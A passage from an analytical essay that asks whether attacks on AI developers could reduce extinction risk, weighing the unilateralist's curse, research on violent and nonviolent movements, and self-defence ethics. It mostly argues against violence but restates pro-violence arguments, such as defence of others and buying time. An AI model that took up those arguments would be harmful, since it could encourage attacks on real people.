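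A reply in the same discussion asked people with very high estimates where their remaining hope comes from. The commenter conceded that if it comes from attacks that successfully stop research, "violence might make sense from that perspective", but would then question the person's sanity. If it comes from international agreements, or from companies taking the danger more seriously, violence puts that hope at risk.

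Suppose someone gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, made up of a 0.9% chance that governments reach an agreement in time and a 0.1% chance that superintelligence turns out to be harmless. An attack that halved the chance of an agreement would cut the chance of survival by almost half, to 0.55%, even though the risk of extinction would rise only from 99% to 99.45%.

A harder case appears in a comment on *Terrorism is bad actually*, a blog post about the taunt that safety advocates should be bombing datacenters. The commenter imagines someone who thinks international cooperation is hopeless and the danger is imminent. Violence might not change the outcome, the commenter concedes, "but could it buy a month or two of normalcy for your loved ones?" The commenter thinks refusing is more honourable, but that justifying the refusal takes a further argument, beyond worries about AI.

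The formula doesn't cover this case because it includes only whether extinction happens, not when, but timing can be added. If the average person would otherwise live about 40 more years, a month is one 480th of that. Even an attack that was certain to give everyone on Earth an extra month would therefore do more harm than good if it cut humanity's chance of survival by more than about a fifth of a percentage point, without counting the attack's victims or any future generations. A month is also a generous estimate, since other companies would keep working.

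### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who carefully estimates how an act would affect the risk can still conclude that it would help when it would do harm. The chance that someone acts on such a mistake grows with the number of people who are free to act on their own estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of many people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the act's value is the most likely to do it.

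One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues model a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. If each person has a chance m of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − m)^N.

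Suppose an act's true value is −1, and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person will judge the act good only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 82% among ten people and over 99% among thirty. The table also shows an act three times as bad, which only about one person in 740 would misjudge.

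| People able to act alone | At least one misjudges an act worth −1 | At least one misjudges an act worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.3% |
| 30 | over 99% | 4% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 74% |

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that as a group grows, the chance that at least one member will mistake a harmful act for a good one approaches certainty, unless the size of errors is capped too low for anyone to make that mistake. Millions of people worry about AI, so even if almost all of them judge violence correctly, a few probably won't.

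These figures assume that the act is harmful, so they can't prove that violence is harmful. They do give anyone who favours violence a reason to distrust their own judgment when nearly everyone with the same goal disagrees. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and ten people judge it with the same errors as before. If one thinks it is good and nine think it is bad, the odds are about 600,000 to one that it is bad.

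Bidders in auctions have a similar problem, known as the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much people should lower their estimates in the same way before acting alone. In their example, each person should act only if they think the act is worth at least 0.54 when there are two people, or at least 1 when there are four.

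Few people can do such calculations about real decisions, so the paper also suggests simpler rules. One, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," is to defer to existing laws and customs wherever doing so would lift the curse. People who follow this rule don't have to change their minds.

### Shared errors and famous rebels

The 82% and 99% figures assume that people make errors independently, but people who read the same forums don't. If ten people shared the same error, the chance that at least one misjudged the act would drop back to 16%, but if one misjudged it, all ten would. If their errors were only partly shared, the chance would be somewhere in between.

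Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share the same errors. In the comments on a LessWrong post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, someone imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. That majority supplies only one judgment. If the nine people who opposed the act in the example above had all copied one person, the odds would be even instead of 600,000 to one.

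The argument from consensus is a little weaker because many of the safety advocates who reject violence have read the same few writers. But they don't all follow one thinker. According to *Terrorism is bad actually*, safety advocates who agree on very little else all condemn violence. Most people outside the movement also condemn it, and they didn't get that view from LessWrong.

People may also share a bias towards acting. *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* summarizes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so an act can seem to benefit others when it doesn't. Such a bias would make the curse worse. If everyone overrated the act worth −1 by half a point on average, a single person would wrongly judge it beneficial 31% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so more than 97% of the time.

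The main objection to the unilateralist's curse is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same worry about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. They admit that following their principle might not have improved history overall, but suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

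The objection is a good argument against a rule of never acting without the group's approval. It gives much less support to violence, because Schindler is famous for saving people and Petrov for holding back. When commenters on the post discussed technologies that let one person change history, one brought up weapons and assassination, but wished that none of the assassinations that came to mind had happened.

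Armstrong (2016) raises a different reservation in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, that society often deals with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though rivals might have rejected it, because later trials can catch a mistake. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there are no such checks, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. An attack also lacks these checks, since nobody reviews the attacker's decision before people get hurt.

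Armstrong also names future AI as a case that combines all of these conditions, so the argument applies to AI developers too. If several companies could each build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to build it first. Anyone who uses the curse to criticize a lone attacker should be willing to apply it to a lone company. The curse is a reason for rules that bind every company, but applying it to companies doesn't make a lone attacker's judgment more reliable.

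### Does the same doubt undermine the warning?

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter said that people who feel certain enough to justify violence are probably mistaken. Someone replied, "OK, so then AI doomers admit it's likely they're mistaken?" The question is fair, because if safety advocates can't trust their judgment about violence, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust their judgment about AI.

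Some of the doubt also applies to estimates of the risk. Among many estimates of the same thing, the highest is likely to be too high and the lowest too low, so Yampolskiy's 99.99% deserves more suspicion than a typical estimate, as does the lowest one. Someone whose estimate is far from the rest of the field's should probably move it towards the middle, but even the AI researchers' median of 5% is alarming. A median avoids this problem because no single extreme estimate sets it, though it can still be wrong if most of the people surveyed share an error.

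It is also harder to judge whether violence would help than whether AI is dangerous. A would-be attacker has to be right both about AI and about how companies, governments and the public would react. An excellent computer scientist might predict those reactions badly.

The bigger difference between a warning and an attack is what happens when the person behind it is wrong. Other people can argue with a mistaken warning, and it leads to a law only if many of them accept it, but one convinced person can carry out a mistaken attack. A commenter on the post about the unilateralist's curse recommended that people form their own views but rely on a range of views when choosing important actions: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Someone who follows this advice can keep a p(doom) of 90%, argue for it in public and still refuse to act on it alone.

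Lawful action has its own version of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, whoever most underrates it can block it. For example, if a treaty on superintelligence needed every signatory to ratify it, one government that thought the danger was exaggerated could stop it from taking effect. This makes treaties less promising and raises P(D|B). It would favour violence only if the same obstacle raised P(D|A) by less, but an attack would not make that government any easier to persuade.

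## Whether private violence would lower the risk

Most people who reject the premise that private violence would lower the risk think attacks would stop too little of the AI industry's work to matter for long, and that the public and political reaction would make things worse. The usual reply to the first point is that any delay helps because it gives people more time to find a solution.

### Why stopping part of the work changes little

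Thousands of researchers on several continents develop advanced AI, and their employers have enormous budgets. Yudkowsky argues that removing any one person or company would not change where AI is heading. If the head of a leading AI company decided that superintelligence was too dangerous and tried to close the company, its owners would replace them. If the owners agreed to close it, its researchers would join rivals. No researcher is indispensable either, because many people are looking for the next advance and somebody else would find it a few months later.

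*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research areas in the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died early. The scientists' former collaborators published less in those areas, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. AI research depends more on money and computing power than most biology does, so the comparison is loose, but the study gives no support to the idea that a field stalls when it loses a leading scientist.

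With many other problems, people can make progress in proportion to their effort. If campaigners stop one coal-fired power station, there is a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But if the warnings about superintelligence are right, a single uncontrolled system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Cutting AI research by 5% would therefore probably delay the danger slightly rather than make the world 5% safer.

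The delay would also be less than 5%, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of researchers. As a made-up example, suppose superintelligence is five years away and the speed of progress depends on the square root of the number of researchers. Permanently losing 5% of them would delay it by about seven weeks. If companies replaced them after six months, the delay would be less than five days.

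One objection to this argument is that, if everyone is replaceable, a researcher who resigns in protest also achieves nothing, and neither does a town that refuses a datacenter. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought it was too dismissive of local efforts for this reason. But lawful protest can persuade people even when it hardly slows the technology. Anthropic lost only one employee when Jacob Coxon resigned, but several of the industry's most alarming public estimates followed within weeks. An attack also attracts attention, so both have to be judged partly by their effect on public opinion.

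### How much time would a delay buy?

Many safety advocates are campaigning for delay, so they can't dismiss its value. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If attacks could cause a delay that long, the critics would have a point.

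A recent voluntary pause gives some idea of how hard it is to gain time. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay, of at least six weeks, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

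The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continued. It therefore shows that a company can lose weeks of one activity but only days of overall progress. A six-week interruption that also stopped the other research would presumably delay progress by more than two or three days. On the other hand, Anthropic chose its pause and planned to spend the time improving security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). A company recovering from an attack would have less attention to spare for alignment. The model also doesn't cover how governments and rivals would react to force.

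The gaps between companies suggest a rough limit on how long stopping one of them could delay AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader disappeared, another company would reach the same point a few months later. Even if every US company stopped, Chinese developers would get there in about a year at their present pace, or somewhat later if they have been learning from American models.

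Rules that apply repeatedly can gain more time than a single interruption. Amodei has proposed that after training a much stronger model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because each new AI model would bring another wait. As their title suggests, they were disappointed by how short the delay was. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

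It would take little political damage to cancel out the gain from an attack. Suppose an attack delayed superintelligence by five days but made lawmakers less willing to require a 60-day wait. If it cut the chance of that law by more than about eight percentage points, it would lose more time than it gained. For an agreement that would have delayed superintelligence by ten years, a drop of about a seventh of a percentage point would be enough.

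Replaceability suggests that an attack would gain little time, but opponents of violence still have to show that the political damage would outweigh that gain.

### The feared backlash

The longest list of possible damage comes from *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post that tries to show that even someone who cares only about consequences should reject violence. Apart from the risk that frightened companies would speed up and become more secretive, it predicts that:

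- The public would come to see the whole movement as extremist, and critics could dismiss its arguments without answering them.
- Politicians would cancel meetings with safety advocates, and payment companies and venues would refuse to serve them.
- Governments would treat AI as a security matter and move decisions from public hearings to defence agencies.
- China, which tolerates no violence by private groups, would refuse to deal with any movement linked to it, which could end the hope of a treaty.
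- AI companies would treat employees who raise concerns as security threats, and cautious researchers would leave the field or never enter it.

Opponents could even stage an attack and blame it on safety advocates, who would struggle to prove their innocence. The post offers only reasoning about what is likely, with no data. A commenter pointed out that its mistakes might go uncorrected, because people who favour terrorism are unlikely to join the debate. The writer had asked two AI systems to look for errors but rejected one's suggestion to add the strongest case for violence, fearing that people would quote it out of context.

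Another commenter doubted that the public would blame a movement's mainstream for the actions of a separate radical faction. The commenter said that radical environmental groups are clearly distinct from ordinary climate campaigners and haven't had much effect on them. But an AI safety advocate who has written about the same history argues that arson and sabotage by a small number of environmental activists brought the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and left people thinking environmentalists are more radical than they are. Both could be right, since a movement can get a derogatory label and still win many of its campaigns.

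AI safety advocates may find it harder to distance themselves from an attack. Their opponents were already saying that belief in AI extinction risk leads to violence before anyone attacked an AI company because of that belief, so an attack would seem to confirm what people had heard.

### What has happened since April 2026

Events since the attack on Altman's home partly test these predictions. The evidence for a crackdown is fairly strong, but much of it concerns opposition to datacenters, and it is hard to say how much the attack contributed.

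In May, Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres. The reports showed a national shift towards monitoring a broad category of "anti-tech" people and activities. The Miami Herald, drawing on the same investigation, reported that officials had removed or arrested speakers at datacenter hearings in at least six states. But the monitoring follows a presidential memorandum from September 2025, more than six months before the attack, so violence didn't start the effort, though it may have added urgency.

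Similarly, the Justice Department's stated concern in a September 2026 warning was foreign influence, not violence. The department threatened criminal liability for people who further "the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including at public demonstrations. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the warning to posts by President Trump that blamed China for opposition to AI.

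Companies have also become more guarded, and major AI firms are hiring counter-terrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a tool to follow anti-AI activism. Researchers cited by AlterNet warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence. If they are right, a crackdown could lead to more attacks and then to a harsher crackdown.

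The prediction that violence would discredit the whole cause has been less accurate. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run and its chief executive was asking for legislation, which is more than safety advocates could have expected a year earlier. New York also announced a temporary halt to datacenter construction, after several violent incidents. The National (2026) reports that Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, complained at a panel discussion in July that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. The post predicted this kind of guilt by association, but it evidently didn't stop the regulation in New York.

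The timing of these successes is weak evidence that the attacks caused them. Hundreds of organizations in 42 states have formed to block datacenters, according to figures from the tracking project Data Center Watch, cited in the Miami Herald. The New York halt was meant to allow time to study water use and the environment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

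The successes also don't show that the cause could survive a campaign of violence. So far individuals have carried out a few attacks, and the leading safety advocates immediately condemned the one on Altman's home. The main danger described in the post was a movement that the public associates with violence, and a movement that openly supported attacks would probably fare much worse. The prediction about China is harder to check, because diplomats rarely explain in public why they have stopped listening to someone.

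### What studies of other movements have found

The best-known evidence for nonviolence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), which compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Their aims included overthrowing a government, ending an occupation and winning independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The book argues that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because many more people are willing to join them. A large, varied crowd is harder to repress, and soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when they have friends and relatives in it.

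Safety advocates often cite this result, but it is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found "no clear basis" for the claim that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. In *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, they say that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its conclusion, and that other results change with modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and defended their conclusion in an August working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong" (listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*). Until other researchers have weighed the two sides, nobody should rely heavily on the claim that nonviolence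 works twice as well.

Abrahms (2006) studied terrorism more directly in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*. He examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, and found that they had achieved three of the 42 announced policy goals he identified, or 7%. The groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed, whatever they demanded.

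Abrahms thinks this happens because people infer attackers' goals from the effects of their attacks. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, so concessions look pointless even if its actual demand is modest. Employees of AI companies are civilians, so if Abrahms is right, someone who attacked them and asked for a safety law would have trouble convincing people that the law was the real goal.

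The sample behind the 7% figure may leave out successes, because a group that had won and disbanded before 2001 would not have been on the list. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, avoided this problem by looking at 268 groups that had stopped operating since 1968. About 10% had stopped because they won, and police work or a move into ordinary politics had ended most of the others. The 10% success rate is also low, though some causes that used violence would have failed without it too.

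Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared peaceful and violent protests within a single movement, the Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violence by protesters moved news coverage and public concern towards crime and control. To estimate its effect on the 1968 election, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets regardless of their politics. The violent protests probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, enough to have decided the election. These were riots involving large crowds, mostly after the murder of Martin Luther King, so the public might react differently to a lone attacker.

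Experiments can better isolate the effect on public opinion. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of studies in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then said how they felt about the cause. Nonviolence raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which means the average person who read about nonviolent protests would be more supportive than about 60% of those who read about violent ones.

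Violence had no significant effect in the same analysis (d = −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). That range is consistent with either a modest loss of sympathy or a small gain, so the experiments are only weak evidence that violence reduces sympathy, though they are good evidence that peaceful protest increases it.

### Evidence that violence sometimes works

The most troubling study for opponents of violence is *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2011), on attacks against abortion providers in the United States. These included more than 300 acts of extreme violence between 1973 and 2003. Using records of attacks, providers, abortions and births, Jacobson and Royer found that the violence reduced abortion services in the areas where it happened. The overall effect was much smaller because many women travelled elsewhere.

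Attacks on abortion providers are probably a closer comparison than a revolution, because the attackers were trying to stop a service and to some extent succeeded. But an opponent of abortion could count each abortion prevented as a success, even if thousands of others went ahead. Someone trying to prevent superintelligence gains almost nothing if the work moves to another company or country, and AI developers can move their work more easily than many women seeking abortions could travel.

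Riots have sometimes helped a cause as well. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared Los Angeles-area votes on statewide education funding measures before and after the city's 1992 riot, and found that support for spending on public schools rose. The sociologist Benjamin Case has argued more broadly that riots in the United States benefit social movements and can empower participants. Martin, in *Towards strategic rioting?*, replies that Case compared riots with ordinary peaceful demonstrations, which may be too routine in the United States to count as nonviolent action as researchers use the term. Strikes and boycotts, for example, put much more pressure on opponents than a march with a permit does.

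Violence by one group may also make another look more reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, using imaginary climate and animal rights groups. People supported a moderate group more when a different group in the same movement used radical tactics. This supports the commenter who expected the public to tell the factions apart, but the participants had a clear description of each group and no personal fear of either. Research on real mass movements suggests that organized armed violence tends to reduce a peaceful movement's chances of success, while less organized violence, such as rioting, has more mixed effects.

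One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected that the whole literature has a publication bias, arguing that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. That would make violence look less effective than it is. The worry is reasonable, and social pressure on this subject must be strong. But journals did publish the studies of abortion providers and the Los Angeles riot, and if reviewers were suppressing every inconvenient result, the published experiments would probably show more harm from violence than a d of −0.04.

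The same commenter argued that experiments with news articles miss the effects of fear, because a successful violent group can frighten people out of criticizing it or even calling it violent. This may be true of a militia that controls a town, but it is much less likely for a handful of people facing companies that can afford private security and the police forces of several countries.

How far this evidence applies to AI depends on what a campaign needs. The campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied mostly wanted to remove a government or drive out an occupier, and the violent ones were mainly armed insurgencies. AI safety advocates want existing governments to pass a law and negotiate a treaty. They need cooperation from legislators, officials and some AI researchers, who can easily refuse, and they don't need soldiers to desert. That gives advocates a reason to expect violence to hurt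 a policy campaign more than it hurts a revolution, but the study of revolutions doesn't test this. The American Revolution, a favourite counterexample, doesn't test it either, because the colonists had their own assemblies and an army, and they wanted to end British rule rather than persuade the British government to regulate an industry.

The experiments and Wasow's work are more relevant because they deal with public opinion and elections. They give fairly good reason to expect peaceful campaigning to help the cause, and weaker reason to expect violence to hurt it. The efficacy premise would need evidence that violence can stop an activity that can move to another country, and none of the contrary studies provides it.

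### Could violence on a larger scale work?

The arguments so far apply best to isolated attacks. The LessWrong writer who was trying to answer a frightened friend thinks safety advocates should also have considered what would happen if many people acted together. If violence stopped most of the world's AI research at once, rivals could not just take over the work. The writer admits that the survivors would be terrified and that development would stop for a while.

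The writer replies that such a plan would be harder to organize than a worldwide legal ban. Thousands of people would have to agree to mass murder or mass destruction and keep it secret. If each of 1,000 participants had only a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would tell is about 1 in 23,000. Many participants would be recruiting from a movement whose members condemn violence, and at least one safety advocate has already warned AI companies about a fellow activist who seemed dangerous.

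A ban also needs a lot of cooperation, but its supporters can seek it openly. They can publish a draft, lose a vote and try again the next year. They can also start with smaller laws, such as a waiting period or mandatory testing, and extend them as more people agree. Partial success would not help a violent plan, because a small attack would put everyone on guard.

A ban may still be unlikely, because the United States and China would both have to accept it and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Someone could reasonably conclude that a ban and private violence are both hopeless. But a ban at least has a rough precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other and still cooperated on rules to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since neither expected to benefit from a nuclear war.

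The effects of large-scale violence would also have to last. People would still know how to build AI, demand for it would remain, and governments that saw it as vital to national security would have strong reasons to restart the work under military protection. To prevent that, the attackers would have to find and stop new projects all over the world for years while governments pursued them. Only governments have the inspectors, courts and police to do anything like that.

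## Whether violence would be permissible if it worked

When advocates say that violence would fail, critics often ask whether they would support it if it worked. In April 2026 one poster told Yudkowsky that the "only logical reasons" for rejecting smaller acts of violence were that they "aren't as effective".

Zvi answers that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Critics assume that anyone who calls violence ineffective, without also calling it immoral, must be willing to commit it. When advocates call it both, critics object that the advocates never promised to condemn it if it worked. Zvi calls this line of attack perhaps the worst argument of all. He compares the second objection to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry that they didn't offer the reassurance before being asked.

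Zvi thinks safety advocates stress that violence would fail because almost everyone already agrees that it is immoral, so the less obvious point needs explaining. Yudkowsky's reason is that some people won't believe safety advocates are too moral to attack anyone, but even they can follow an argument that attacks would not work.

Some readers find absolute language like Zvi's unsatisfying, because it leaves people like the frightened friend on LessWrong without an answer. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's April essay noted that long arguments that terrorism wouldn't work make some people uneasy, because they expect to hear loudly that it is wrong.

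Zvi is right that nobody has to say which crimes they would refuse to commit in hypothetical situations. But one premise of the argument for violence is that no side constraint forbids it, and evidence that violence fails can't show whether that premise is true. Asking whether violence would be permissible if it worked is a way to test the premise.

### Defence of others

The strongest moral argument for the inference is that attacking AI developers would be defence of other people. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a bystander may use force, even lethal force, to stop a murder. According to one of the posts that Zvi reprints, it makes sense to try to hurt an AI executive if you really think that executive is going to kill children.

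The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains the two main ways philosophers justify such force. One is that the person harmed is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because of what they are doing. A man who tries to kill a rival out of jealousy is liable, so the rival does not wrong him by fighting back.

A *lesser-evil* justification applies when the person harmed still has the right to life. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. That person has done nothing to lose the right to life, so the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think the victims of such choices are owed compensation.

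The comparison with stopping a murderer works only if AI developers are liable to defensive force, meaning that they have lost their usual right not to be attacked. Even then, force must be necessary and proportionate, and it normally needs a reasonable prospect of success. The law has also traditionally required that the threat be imminent.

Force is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive for the good it achieves. It would be wrong to kill someone to avoid a slap, even if there were no other way to avoid it. An attack that prevented extinction would easily pass this test, even though harm to bystanders needs a much stronger justification than harm to an attacker. But the test depends on the good the force achieves, not the size of the danger, so the harm done by an attack that delayed superintelligence by five days would have to be proportionate to the good of a five-day delay.

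Force is necessary only if no less harmful option would work, and harm to people who are liable counts for less than harm to people who are not. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a victim who can either break the attacker's arm or injure a bystander less severely should break the attacker's arm.

Whether violence is necessary also depends on each option's chance of success. Suppose killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim. If breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance, killing him probably counts as necessary. That is much less clear if breaking his arm has a 70% chance. A critic can therefore reply that a treaty on AI is too unlikely to be a real alternative to violence. This reply is weaker because campaigners don't have to choose once, in a split second, as the victim does. They can keep trying for years, and they can also do safety research or persuade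 a company to slow down.

Some philosophers would count even more alternatives when judging whether violence is necessary. Suppose you have time to save only one of two people, Alice or Vicky. You would have to kill Alice's attacker to save her, but a loud noise would scare off Vicky's. Killing is therefore necessary to save Alice, but not to save a life. If necessity should be judged in the second way, someone considering an attack to protect humanity would have to compare it with everything else they could do to protect humanity, including working to prevent pandemics or nuclear war.

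A threat is imminent if the harm is about to happen. Many philosophers treat imminence as a rough guide to necessity, because people who face a distant threat usually have time to try something other than violence. Several of the alarming estimates from the autumn of 2026 covered the next three to ten years. That is a short time, but it is long enough for elections, court cases and negotiations. Someone who thought the catastrophe was weeks away could claim that it was imminent, but they would have to be right about the timing as well as the danger.

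The hypothetical grants that violence would work, so it meets the condition about success. Some people doubt that defensive force needs any prospect of success at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man surrounded by killers. He could shoot one or two of them but has no real hope of surviving. Shooting them can't be necessary to save him if it can't save him, yet many people think he may fight. Daniel Statman, who raised the case, suggests that the man would be defending his honour.

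A critic could argue that if everyone is going to die, people, like the man, may fight back even if it won't save them. But AI developers, unlike the man's attackers, aren't trying to kill anyone. And while the man has almost nothing left to lose, a futile attack on AI developers could ruin whatever chance of survival humanity had left.

### The developer who thinks the work is safe

Zvi thinks most people who say they aren't worried about extinction mean it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who sincerely believes their work is harmless can be liable to defensive force.

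The most lenient view is that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so a developer who reasonably believes the work is safe is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson took the strictest view, that blame is irrelevant. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff and the man is about to crush you, Thomson thought you may kill the falling man, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) takes a position in between, that people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they aren't to blame for it.

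McMahan's main example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver chose to do something that everyone knows carries a small risk to others, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for the harm to fall on the driver than on the pedestrian. He contrasts this with a man whose phone a villain has secretly connected to a bomb. The man would kill someone by making a call, but he has no reason to suspect it, so he isn't liable.

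A developer who has heard the warnings is more like the driver than the man with the phone. Some developers themselves put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. McMahan also considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and can't find a principled distinction between that driver and one going to the shops. So if a system really were about to kill people, its developer's good intentions might not settle whether violence against the developer was permissible.

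That helps the critic, but less than it may seem, because liability on this view depends on what someone's work would actually cause. McMahan imagines two drivers who take the same risk, but one car swerves towards the other. Only the driver of the swerving car is liable, because taking a risk doesn't make someone liable unless they also cause the threat.

Nobody can tell in advance which AI developers, if any, are in that driver's position. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, and ten companies are equally likely to build the system responsible. Each company then has a 3% chance of building it, so an attack on any one of them would have a 97% chance of targeting people who weren't going to build it. Even if all ten share responsibility for the race between them, as a critic could argue, there is a 70% chance that none of them will cause extinction.

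The attacker is in a worse moral position than the developer. In another of McMahan's cases, a frightened householder mistakes a harmless stranded motorist for the motorist's twin brother, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. The mistake is understandable, and McMahan finds the case difficult, but he thinks the householder is liable to defensive force. The householder knows that he is threatening someone, so he is responsible for making sure that the threat isn't unjust. Someone who attacks a developer also knows this, while a developer who thinks the work is safe doesn't know that he is threatening anyone.

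Other philosophers would protect the developer more. Seth Lazar objects that people who take a foreseeable risk and have bizarre bad luck haven't done enough to lose their protection against being killed. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for someone who bears some responsibility for a threat but isn't to blame for it, such as a person who mistakenly, but with good reason, thinks a risky activity will do no harm. Bazargan and some other philosophers think that liability may justify only part of the harm done to someone, and that the rest needs a lesser-evil justification.

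Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* that innocent aggressors lose only their right against *necessary* defence. On that view, a sincere developer would keep the right not to be attacked as long as a law or treaty could avert the danger.

These distinctions also give people a reason to be careful with words. Zvi asks people who worry about AI to stop calling its developers "mass murderers", even if they think the label is accurate. But he defends saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies: "Not moral blame. Cause and effect." Calling someone a murderer suggests that others may use force to stop them, while saying that their mistake could lead to disaster suggests correcting it.

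*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a forum post on whether supporting an AI company breaks a moral rule, similarly argues that critics who think people are wrong about what their work will do should tell them so, rather than accuse them of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critics' beliefs. Developers who do expect their work to be dangerous can't say that the rule doesn't apply to them. They usually say that less careful rivals would otherwise build the same technology first, which is also a claim that people can check and dispute.

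### Side constraints and thresholds

If developers aren't liable to lethal force, anyone who defends killing them has to show that it is the lesser evil. Side constraints, which forbid treating people in certain ways even when doing so would lead to a better outcome, are an obstacle to that argument. Most people accept at least one such constraint, since they think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs.

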